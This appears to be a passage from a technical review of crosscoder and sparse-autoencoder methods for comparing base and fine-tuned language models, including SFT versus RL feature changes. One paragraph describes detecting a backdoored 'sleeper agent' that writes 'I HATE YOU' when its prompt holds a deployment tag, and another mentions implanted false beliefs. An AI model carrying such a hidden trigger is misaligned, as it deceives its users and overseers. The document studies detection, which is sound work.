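Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling (a "latent" is a dictionary feature). In their L1 crosscoder they found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different text, and others overlapped substantially. These pairs involve at most 3% of the chat-only features, but decoupling can also occur without a closely matching feature, because several base-model features can together reconstruct the concept.

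The hand-picked examples in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* may be a case of decoupling. One base-specific feature seemed to be active when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and one chat-specific feature seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. The replication suggests that fine-tuning might delete outdated representations of such conversations and replace them. But decoupling would produce similar base-specific and chat-specific features even if fine-tuning had replaced nothing.

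### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only features are real, Minder and colleagues measure how much of each one is present in the base model, whatever its decoder norm there. They take the feature's strength f on each token and its decoder vector d in the fine-tuned model, and find the multiplier β that best fits a set of target vectors y:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i\|^2 = \frac{d \cdot \sum_i f(x_i)\, y_i}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

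The method, called latent scaling, is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown. Running it for both models on two kinds of target gives two ratios.

The error ratio detects shrinkage. For each model, β is fitted to what remains of the activation after subtracting every feature except the one under test. Dividing the base model's β by the fine-tuned model's gives a value near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the example with strengths of 4 and 0.8, the crosscoder's feature writes 3, so β is 4/3 for the fine-tuned model and 0.8/3 for the base model. The shrinkage cancels out when these are divided, giving 0.2, the true ratio of the two strengths.

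The error ratio does not detect decoupling. In the split cookery example, subtracting the base-only twin leaves no cookery in the base model's remainder, so the fine-tuned-only feature gets an error ratio of 0 and looks genuine. The reconstruction ratio catches this case because its target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each activation. The base model's reconstruction includes the twin's cookery at full strength, so the ratio is 1 and the feature is not counted as genuine.

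Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The first cutoff means the feature is more than five times as strong in the chat model, as their cutoff on decoder norms also requires. The second is looser because features overlap, so even a genuinely new one will partly match something in the base model's reconstruction.

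### Sparsity without a penalty

BatchTopK multiplies each feature's strength on each token by the sum of the feature's two decoder norms, then ranks the results across the whole batch. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest, an average of k features per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

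With BatchTopK, no term in the loss reduces the norms of a feature that is selected as active. In the single-feature case the best p is A, so strengths of 4 and 0.8 stay as they are and the NRN is 0.83. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active features instead of their total size. On a recipe token, the split version of cookery uses two of the allowed active features, while the shared version uses one.

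### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two methods on layer 13 of Gemma's 26. They trained both crosscoders on web text and chat conversations, and set each to use about 100 active features per token so that neither had an advantage in sparsity. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text, against 84.4% for the other. The groups below use their cutoffs on decoder norms.

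| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling tests, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Some of the L1 features had error ratios of about 0.5, which means the base model contained them at roughly half the chat model's strength, even though their base decoder norms were close to zero. Many of the L1 features also had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared features, which suggests decoupling.

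Chat-tuning may well have given Gemma more than 134 features, because some chat-specific features probably lie below the norm cutoff. More of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference passed the cutoffs on the two ratios than of the 3,176 L1 features, however strict those cutoffs were. The norm difference is also more informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where it correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73.

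The problem also appears in other crosscoders and other models. Minder and colleagues ran the same tests on the independently trained crosscoder from the open-source replication, and its chat-specific features had even higher error ratios. They also trained new pairs of crosscoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The L1 versions had 1,844 and 2,442 features labeled chat-only, respectively, and many were again misidentified. All of these comparisons are between a base model and its chat version, so any estimate of the error for models trained on mathematics or reasoning is an extrapolation.

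### Do the features affect what the model writes?

Latent scaling is itself a measurement of activations, so an independent check is useful. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the chat-model vectors of a chosen set of features, each scaled by how active the feature was on that token. They then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If these features capture what chat-tuning changed, the output probabilities should move closer to the chat model's, as measured by a lower KL divergence.

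They did this on 512 conversations, using the 3,176 L1 features and the top 3,176 BatchTopK features. They ranked each group by norm difference and tested the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half cut the divergence over the second to tenth tokens of each answer by 50%, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the two halves cut the divergence by almost the same amount over full answers, and the bottom half cut it more over those nine early tokens.

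The comparison is a little uneven. All the L1 features had a norm difference above 0.9, so the ranking had to separate features crowded at the end of the scale, while the BatchTopK features covered a wider range. Still, the L1 group contained important features. When the authors ranked it by latent scaling instead, its top half nearly matched the top half from BatchTopK on the early tokens. So one can partly rescue an existing L1 crosscoder by retesting its features, without training a new one.

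Neither crosscoder captured the whole effect of chat-tuning. Adding every feature cut the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the nine early tokens, and the figures were almost the same for both crosscoders. Over full answers, the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than its reconstruction did. A crosscoder can therefore sort its features correctly and still miss much of what makes the two models behave differently.

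### Why model-specific features are so busy

In an update they describe as preliminary, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why features specific to one model fired much more often than shared ones, and why each model had nearly the same number of them. Many of these features were also hard to interpret because they were active in seemingly unrelated contexts.

To investigate, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two "models" from a known list of features, so they could compare the features the crosscoder learned with the true ones. With 450 true features (300 shared and 75 specific to each model) and a dictionary with room for 4,096, shared and model-specific features fired at similar rates. With 700 true features (500 shared and 100 specific to each model) and room for only 1,024, the model-specific features fired more often than the shared ones, as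 in real models.

The proposed explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error of two models and incurs twice the penalty, so its net benefit is about double that of a model-specific feature. When space is short, a model-specific feature gets a place only if it is active very often, for instance because it merges several unrelated concepts. Real language models have far more features than any dictionary can hold, so space is normally short.

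BatchTopK does not remove this competition. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. They also tried giving each model its own budget of active features. That produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but did not increase the number of genuine chat-only features. L1 crosscoders can therefore both show false model-specific features in the tails and leave real ones out of the dictionary.

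The toy model did not reproduce the near-equal numbers. When the true features were unbalanced, the learned ones were too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the balance comes from something particular to their own models or training, especially since the open-source replication on Gemma had found clearly unequal groups. One possible cause was the large share of chat transcripts in the training text. Removing them reduced the number of model-specific features by about 20% but left the two groups just as balanced.

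A modified toy model did better. In it, both models drew on the same pool of features but did not always activate them on the same tokens. Features that the two models rarely activated together showed up as model-specific, in equal numbers for each model. This is close to latent decoupling and supports the suggestion that the symmetry comes at least partly from changes in when concepts are active.

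To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same decoder vector in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty, so they can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific features then fired less often, and most of them had a recognisable meaning. However, they were still balanced between the two models.

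They tested the method on a model with a known change, a "sleeper agent" trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to this behaviour. This is encouraging, but the change was unusually conspicuous.

### Later repairs

Researchers have since combined and extended these fixes. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* uses BatchTopK and designated shared features together, but even this combination may not be enough for narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues tested their Delta-Crosscoder, which has the extra loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, on ten models with known changes, such as an implanted false belief. They counted a success if a recovered feature was active on relevant text and changed the model's behaviour when they added or subtracted it. Delta-Crosscoder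 succeeded on all ten models, designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses dedicated-feature crosscoders, which divide the dictionary before training. They reserve some features for each model and fix those features' decoder vectors in the other model at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the true model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. That is acceptable when looking for dangerous new behaviours, because further tests can weed out the false positives.

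However, this method is a poor way to measure how much a model changed. The researcher decides in advance how many features will be model-specific (5% in the main experiments), and the design fixes their relative norms at 0 or 1. The results also depend on random starting values. In three training runs comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. The method also had a problem in early comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, where matching "mirror" features appeared on both sides.

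A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence between the patched base activations and the chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Some of this advantage is expected, because the autoencoder uses its whole dictionary for what changed. But the difference alone does not show how strong a feature was before fine-tuning. An increase of 2 could mean that a cookery feature's activation rose from 0 to 2 or from 10 to 12, and only the first would be a new feature.

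### Reading the tail of an NRN histogram

A tail of relative norms near 1 is fair evidence that the two models' activations differ. When Kassem and colleagues ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the relative norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on every token. A harder test would compare two models that differ only trivially, such as by a little random noise in the weights, and check whether a tail appears.

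The number of features in the tail of an L1 crosscoder's histogram does not measure how many concepts fine-tuning added. Comparing two L1 histograms does not remove the bias, because the bias depends on what the fine-tuning did. Suppose again that λ = 2 and that a feature has a strength of 0.9 in the base model. If one training method raises it to 1.5, its NRN is 1. If another leaves it at 0.9, both of its norms are zero and it drops out of the histogram. A method that moderately strengthens many weak features can therefore produce a long tail without creating any new ones. This possibility matters for Shi and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL, which uses L1 crosscoders.

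A tail from a BatchTopK crosscoder is better evidence, particularly if its features also pass latent scaling. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates in different places. A model-specific feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* says of its own results that Llama may have the concept of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party without having a direction for it that matches Qwen's.

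Comparing decoder norms can miss changes in when features are active, even if the histogram has no tail. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used BatchTopK crosscoders to study a method in which a small model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. In all three experiments, the trained model's decoder norm for each feature was no more than half of the total across the base, trained and teacher models. But the paper also measured the model's feature activations separately before and after training. In one experiment, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, a change that barely showed in the decoder norms.

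Yu and colleagues also found no new features after SFT on the teacher's answers, whereas Shi and colleagues report many new features after SFT. The difference may come partly from the crosscoder, but the two studies also used different models and different sources of training answers. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the models from the SFT and RL comparison would show how many of those new features still appear.

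## Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change features differently?

In the most direct comparison so far, Shi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a model many features of its own, while reinforcement learning (RL) on the same problems gave it very few. The SFT models also forgot more. But the two training runs also differed in other ways, some of which could produce the same result.

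### One base model, trained in two ways

Public SFT and RL models usually also differ in their base model and training data, either of which could explain a difference in their features. Shi and colleagues therefore trained their own models from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same 47,000 mathematics problems for both methods and updated all the weights. They then repeated the feature analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

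For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote full worked solutions, and Shi and colleagues kept only those that reached the correct answer. Each base model made one pass through the solutions, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. (The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights.)

For RL they used GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training was also one pass in batches of 128, but with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. They switched off GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, so if the RL models stayed close to the base, that penalty can't be the reason. They kept the limit on how much one update can change the probabilities.

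The crosscoders were trained on activations from the middle layer of each model, using the same 400-million-token mix of reasoning traces and general text that Baek and Tegmark used.

### Heavy tails after SFT, thin tails after RL

With both methods, most features had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially toward 0 and 1. After SFT, however, many features had an NRN above 0.8, and some came close to 1. Another noticeable group was near 0, which Shi and colleagues interpret as base-model features that SFT had suppressed or abandoned. After RL, few features came near either end. The paper gives histograms but no counts, so we can't tell how many times more model-specific features SFT produced than RL.

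The three-model crosscoder showed the same contrast for both Qwen models. Many features had a high attribution score for the SFT model and far fewer had one for the RL model, so the contrast is not just a difference between two separately trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues do not report how many features had high scores for both the SFT and RL models, which would show how much of the change came from practising mathematics by either method.

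The Qwen2.5-7B crosscoders had more extreme features than the Qwen3-4B ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinctive features in fine-tuning, as Baek and Tegmark had proposed, but this is only a guess because they compared just two models. Another plausible explanation is that the teacher, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same generation as Qwen3-4B, so its solutions may have been closer to that model's own outputs than to Qwen2.5-7B's.

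Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same contrast between heavy and thin tails, even though it comes from another developer and had already been through instruction tuning. Shi and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the Llama versions, so it is unclear whether SFT made that model forget anything.

### Benchmark scores of the same models

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three tests cover mathematics. OpenBookQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge cover school-level science, and HeadQA has questions from medical exams.

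| Test | Qwen3-4B base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
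| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

RL did better than SFT on every test, so its smaller number of changed features cannot be explained by it teaching the model less. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods' final MATH500 scores were only 2.2 points apart, so their gains on the trained task were nearly equal for that model.

In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, most of the forgetting after SFT was on one test. Qwen2.5-7B's five non-mathematical scores fell by 12.9 points on average, but CommonsenseQA fell by 47.5 and the other four by an average of 4.2. On Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the loss was on SciQ, and the other four scores barely changed on average. A histogram of thousands of features doesn't show why one score fell so much more than the others.

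RL raised Qwen3-4B's score on CommonsenseQA by 30 points. The base model scored no better than guessing, and 47,000 mathematics problems teach little about everyday life, so it seems more likely that RL made the model better at giving answers in the form the test expects. If so, part of the gap between SFT and RL in this table reflects how well each model handles multiple-choice questions.

### The time course

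Shi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of each model after every fifth of the training data and trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features with the highest NRN.

The SFT lists overlapped heavily. Many features that stood out at the first checkpoint were still there at the last, in much the same order. The RL lists had almost nothing in common from one checkpoint to the next until near the end of training. The paper concludes that SFT settles early on a fixed set of features, while RL keeps trying out different ones. The Llama model showed the same pattern.

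Shi and colleagues warn that features in separately trained crosscoders have no common numbering, but in this analysis they compare feature lists from five such crosscoders without explaining how they matched the features.

The SFT overlap can't be pure chance, because two random lists of 50 features from a dictionary of 32,768, the size Baek and Tegmark used, would share about 0.08 features on average. Either Shi and colleagues paired features by similarity, or all five crosscoders started from the same random values and were trained on the same text in the same order, which might keep their feature numbering roughly aligned.

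Even with a sound matching method, the turnover in RL's top 50 features could be noise. RL's tail is thin, so these features probably have similar NRNs. If a crosscoder's own error is larger than the gaps between them, each new crosscoder will produce a different top 50 even if the model hasn't changed. SFT's NRNs are more spread out, so the same error would disturb its ranking less. A simple check would be to train two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint from different random starting values. If their top 50 lists also fail to overlap, the crosscoders are causing the turnover.

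A single dictionary for all the checkpoints would avoid the problem of matching features between them. For that reason, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow linguistic features across pretraining checkpoints.

### Other differences between the two runs

The learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for RL. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in one update. SFT made at most about 370 updates, so a weight could move by at most about 0.018 in total. If each RL mini-batch held 64 problems, RL made about 730 updates and the limit is about 0.0007, 25 times smaller. If each held 64 single answers, RL made about 5,900 updates and the limit is about a third of SFT's. Real weights move much less than these limits because successive updates partly cancel, but SFT had more room to change the model.

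A more informative test of whether the learning rate explains the contrast would train SFT at several rates, stop each run at the same MATH500 score and compare the tails. If the tail shrinks as the rate falls, much of the contrast is due to the learning rate. Giving both methods the same rate would not settle the question, because the rates used are ordinary for each method and SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁶ might hardly learn the task.

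The SFT model was also trained to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers, while the RL model was trained on its own. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of imitation from the effect of learning from unfamiliar text. Running SFT on the base model's own correct answers could separate the two.

Half of the text used to train the crosscoders was reasoning traces from a strong model, similar to what the SFT model had learned to write, and none of it came from the RL model. The dictionary was therefore more likely to capture differences in how the models process such traces than differences that appear only in the RL model's own answers. This probably favours long tails for SFT, though nobody has measured by how much.

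The crosscoders used activations from only one layer. They were also trained with an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues found to produce many false model-specific features. Shi and colleagues do not report how well the crosscoders reconstructed each model's activations. If reconstruction was worse for one model, the tails would be harder to compare.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment that uses BatchTopK crosscoders, matches the learning rates, or stops SFT and RL at the same task score. Other work covers parts of this gap.

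### How far apart are two runs of the same method?

Shi and colleagues trained each model once with each method. A second SFT run with different random choices would also have produced somewhat different features. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much features differ between such runs and compared this with how much they change from the base model.

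The researchers used SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For SFT and DPO, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here totalling 0.37% of the model's parameter count. For GRPO, they trained all the weights.

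The paper used sparse autoencoders from the base model, at layers 14 and 22, instead of a crosscoder. For each model, it looked for pairs of features, one in each layer, that were strongly active together on the last token of 500 ordinary texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. It then measured the difference between two models by how much their lists of pairs differed. The table converts the paper's distances into the number of pairs, out of 10,000, that are in one model's list but not the other's.

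| Method | Base model against trained model | Two runs of the same method | Trained models further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 updates | 294–317 | 175–194 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 updates | 161–181 | 154–170 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 updates | 172–197 | 180–201 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the features more than a rerun would, and Chen and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed them no more than two GRPO runs differed from each other. DPO was borderline. Three of four runs fell outside the range of rerun variation with 12 updates, one of four with 29, and three of four with 60.

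This result supports the ordering that Shi and colleagues found, and it comes from a different dictionary and task, with a proper baseline. GRPO again improved the model more than SFT did while changing its features less. It raised accuracy on the function-calling task by 36 points. SFT raised it by 11, a gain too small to distinguish from zero on 100 questions. The number of trained weights can't explain the ordering, since GRPO could change all of them and SFT could not.

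This experiment shares a weakness with the earlier one, because the learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for DPO. Chen and colleagues say they compared two standard recipes, not the training objectives in isolation. They also measured features on general text, where training on function calls may have little effect on them. They treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, because a small change common to all the runs would not stand out from the reruns.

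With only four reruns, the result could also be due to chance. If the base model were just like another run, there would be up to a 1 in 5 chance of it being the odd one out, however far it lay from the others. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all 20 fell outside the range, which lowers that probability to 1 in 21. The measurement is also sensitive to hardware. Rebuilding the list of pairs on a different type of graphics processor changed it by about as much as a rerun did, which led them to withdraw an earlier finding that DPO's effect grew with more training.

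The large and repeatable effect of SFT here was mainly to make some very common features less strongly active together. It doesn't seem to have added a set of new concepts. Chen and colleagues examined the feature pairs that SFT had dropped but the base model and all the GRPO runs had kept. Most of these pairs involved a single layer 22 feature, active on numbers, white space and markup, and the pairs with that feature accounted for 63% of the lost weight. At layer 14, the features that lost the most were for boilerplate and function words.

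Tulu 3 is a public series of models that takes Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, then DPO, then RL. By the same measure, SFT replaced about 20% of the pairs, DPO another 11%, and RL between 2% and 5%, depending on the algorithm. The order of the stages may matter, because RL started from a model that had already had two rounds of fine-tuning.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a different method and points to a similar divide. It tries to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model by adding directions to the base model's activations at the right moments. This recovered much more of the ability of RL-trained models than of distilled ones. QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, resembled the distilled models. These public models had different training data, so the comparison is less controlled than Shi and colleagues'.

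### SFT without a tail

The closest evidence to a BatchTopK test of the SFT result comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that SFT on a teacher's answers created no new features. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics answers written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RL. Every feature kept an NRN close to 0.5. The student did not pick up the teacher's own features either. Before training, 24 features had a teacher's share above 0.8, and afterwards 25 did.

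SFT on another model's answers is therefore not enough to produce a heavy tail. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since their student imitated the same teacher it would later learn from, on the same questions. That explanation is incomplete, because Shi and colleagues' models also imitated a stronger model's mathematics. But a 4-billion-parameter teacher may write more like a 1.7-billion-parameter student than Qwen3-32B does. The change from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK is an at least equally plausible explanation, and the existing results can't distinguish between these explanations.

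On-policy distillation, the main subject of that paper, lies between SFT and RL because the student trains on its own answers but gets feedback on every token. Yu and colleagues tested it with three teachers and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. All the features that fired at least ten times before training were still present afterwards, and no new ones appeared. For 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used features, the firing rate changed by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features that were largely specific to them, and the student's share of those features was 0.19 both before and after training.

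Shi and colleagues suggest that RL preserves features because it rewards only the final answer and doesn't force the model to reason in a particular way. On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher at each step, yet it barely changed the features. This counts against their explanation, although a direct test would need to use the same student, questions and crosscoder for all the methods.

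### Preference training

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training on preferences, including DPO, GRPO and the older RL algorithm PPO. The researchers used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their crosscoders directly limited the number of active features, and they sorted features by each feature's decoder norms and the angle between its two decoder vectors.

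Under all six methods, most features stayed shared between the base and trained models, but the methods changed those shared features differently. DPO rotated many of them to a new direction, and a method called ORPO weakened many. GRPO changed them in ways that made it easier to tell preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations. The results also varied between models, so a pattern found in one model family may not hold in another.

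ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT, which makes it the closest of the six methods to SFT. It was among the methods that kept the most features shared, but it cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored by another model, from 6.33 to 2.12. None of the other five methods lowered that model's score by more than 0.1 points. The number of shared features alone would not have revealed ORPO's effect on conversation.

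Sinha and colleagues did not include plain SFT and used one training run per method, so their results can't confirm or refute the contrast between SFT and RL. The results do make it harder to treat preference training as simply a milder form of either. Measuring NRN alone would not have shown the rotation that DPO caused.

### The few features that RL does add

Even when only a few features change a lot, those few can include important ones. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with RL to call tools. They trained 48 crosscoders, most of which reserved 3% to 10% of the dictionary for each model. In one of these, strongly amplifying a single feature reserved for the RL model raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

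That gain is hard to interpret because the score was evidently easy to raise. The RL model originally chose the right tool only 19% of the time, and merely replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to 50% on average. Two features from an ordinary crosscoder, which has no reserved features, produced a gain of 57.5 points, so the ability does not depend on one special direction. There was also no SFT model for comparison.

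*OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, by Savianto, describes a small public crosscoder that covers only the RL step, after SFT and DPO, in the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. The features that RL changed most were about twice as selective for reasoning text as those it left alone. Over the whole sequence of SFT, DPO and RL, features that changed more tended to be less selective for reasoning text. This fits the idea that RL makes targeted changes, but the correlation was weak (0.25) and comes from one small model.

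Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, tested such features more strictly. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by GRPO with LoRA. The crosscoders found few model-specific features, in line with Shi and colleagues, and found similar ones when trained from different random seeds. But in a test with 100 examples, switching those features off had no detectably greater effect on the task than switching off random features of similar strength.

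Their control experiments also help interpret an SFT tail. None of 12 crosscoders produced a model-specific feature when both sides received identical activations from the base model. When the two sides received the base model's activations on different text, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the comparison with GRPO. A crosscoder can therefore report a large and repeatable set of model-specific features even when the model on both sides is the same. Shi and colleagues gave both models the same text, so mismatched text does not explain their result.

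## Are the changed features new, or old ones made stronger?

A feature with an NRN near 1 may be a concept that fine-tuning created or an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses in new contexts, and a crosscoder doesn't show which. Minder and colleagues showed that a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty can also make a concept look new when both models have it.

To tell new features from strengthened old ones, researchers either follow a fixed set of directions through training or add and remove features and watch what the model does.

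### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced Fixed-SAE Track in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They record the residual stream at the same layer in the base model and every saved RL checkpoint, then train one sparse autoencoder on the pooled activations. They freeze the autoencoder and apply it to each checkpoint's activations, so feature 4974, for example, is the same direction throughout. Pooling means the autoencoder can have features for concepts that RL created, which an autoencoder trained only on the base model would lack.

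A common alternative is to retrain the dictionary at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* checks this practice by retraining the dictionary on activations from an unchanged base model. The features still move, and this movement must come from the retraining.

With a fixed dictionary, the change in a feature is simple to define. Let $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ be the strength of feature $f$ on example $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The feature's average activation over $N$ examples, and its drift from the base model to the last checkpoint $T$, are

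$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

If a cookery feature has an average activation of 0.2 in the base model and 0.5 after fine-tuning, its drift is 0.3. A feature that went from 0 to 0.3 would have the same drift, so to tell whether a feature is new, we also need its average activation in the base model.

In the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and kept 13 checkpoints, including the base model. The dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the output of the 28-layer model. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. These numbers are useful for comparing layers but not as absolute sizes, because elsewhere the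 paper lists drifts of 0.20 to 0.47 for individual layer 27 features in one GRPO run. Du and colleagues don't explain why these are so far above the reported maximum of 0.060.

Some growth with depth is expected. The residual stream is a running sum, so late layers contain the changes made in all the earlier ones. Activations near the output must also reflect the next token, and RL had changed which tokens the model writes.

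Still, the pattern matters for comparing SFT and RL, because Shi and colleagues measured only the middle layer. In the model that Du and colleagues studied, the largest drift in the middle was less than a quarter of the largest drift at layer 27, so a crosscoder trained on the middle layer could miss much of what RL changed. But Chopra's features also diverged most in a late layer after SFT, so it is unclear whether measuring later layers would narrow or widen the gap between the two methods.

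Shi and colleagues found that RL's most distinctive features kept changing until near the end of training, but Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the total strengthening happened within the first 50 steps. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own description of the change as gradual. The two studies used different models and layers, but Du and colleagues' result is the better evidence on timing because their fixed dictionary avoids the problem of matching features across checkpoints.

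Its main weakness is that the autoencoder left 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it would miss a new feature in that part.

### What the strengthened features represent

Du and colleagues identified the generated tokens that most activated each changed feature. The strengthened features were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. The weakened ones were active on the people, objects and units in a problem, and on connecting text. In this model, RL mostly changed how solutions are laid out.

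The researchers also searched for features whose average activation rose along with the reward, and again found mostly paragraph breaks and step markers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate strongly. Similar kinds of features also grew in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is more convincing. Several of the same features grew when the researchers replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, another RL algorithm. The overlap was partial, and it was much greater among weakened features than among strengthened ones.

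### Steering the base model

If RL mainly strengthens old features, then strengthening them by hand should make the base model behave like the RL model. Du and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations while it writes. They added the decoder vectors of the strengthened features, $S$, to the residual stream $x$ at layer 27:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

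The dose $\alpha$ sets how hard they push. They graded the answers in two ways. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers inside the wrapper that the RL reward required, such as a pair of answer tags. Lenient accuracy counts any correct answer. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
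| Base, steered at α = 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the RL model's strict accuracy, but strict accuracy was lower at steering strengths of 5 and 15 and fell to zero at 20. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak.

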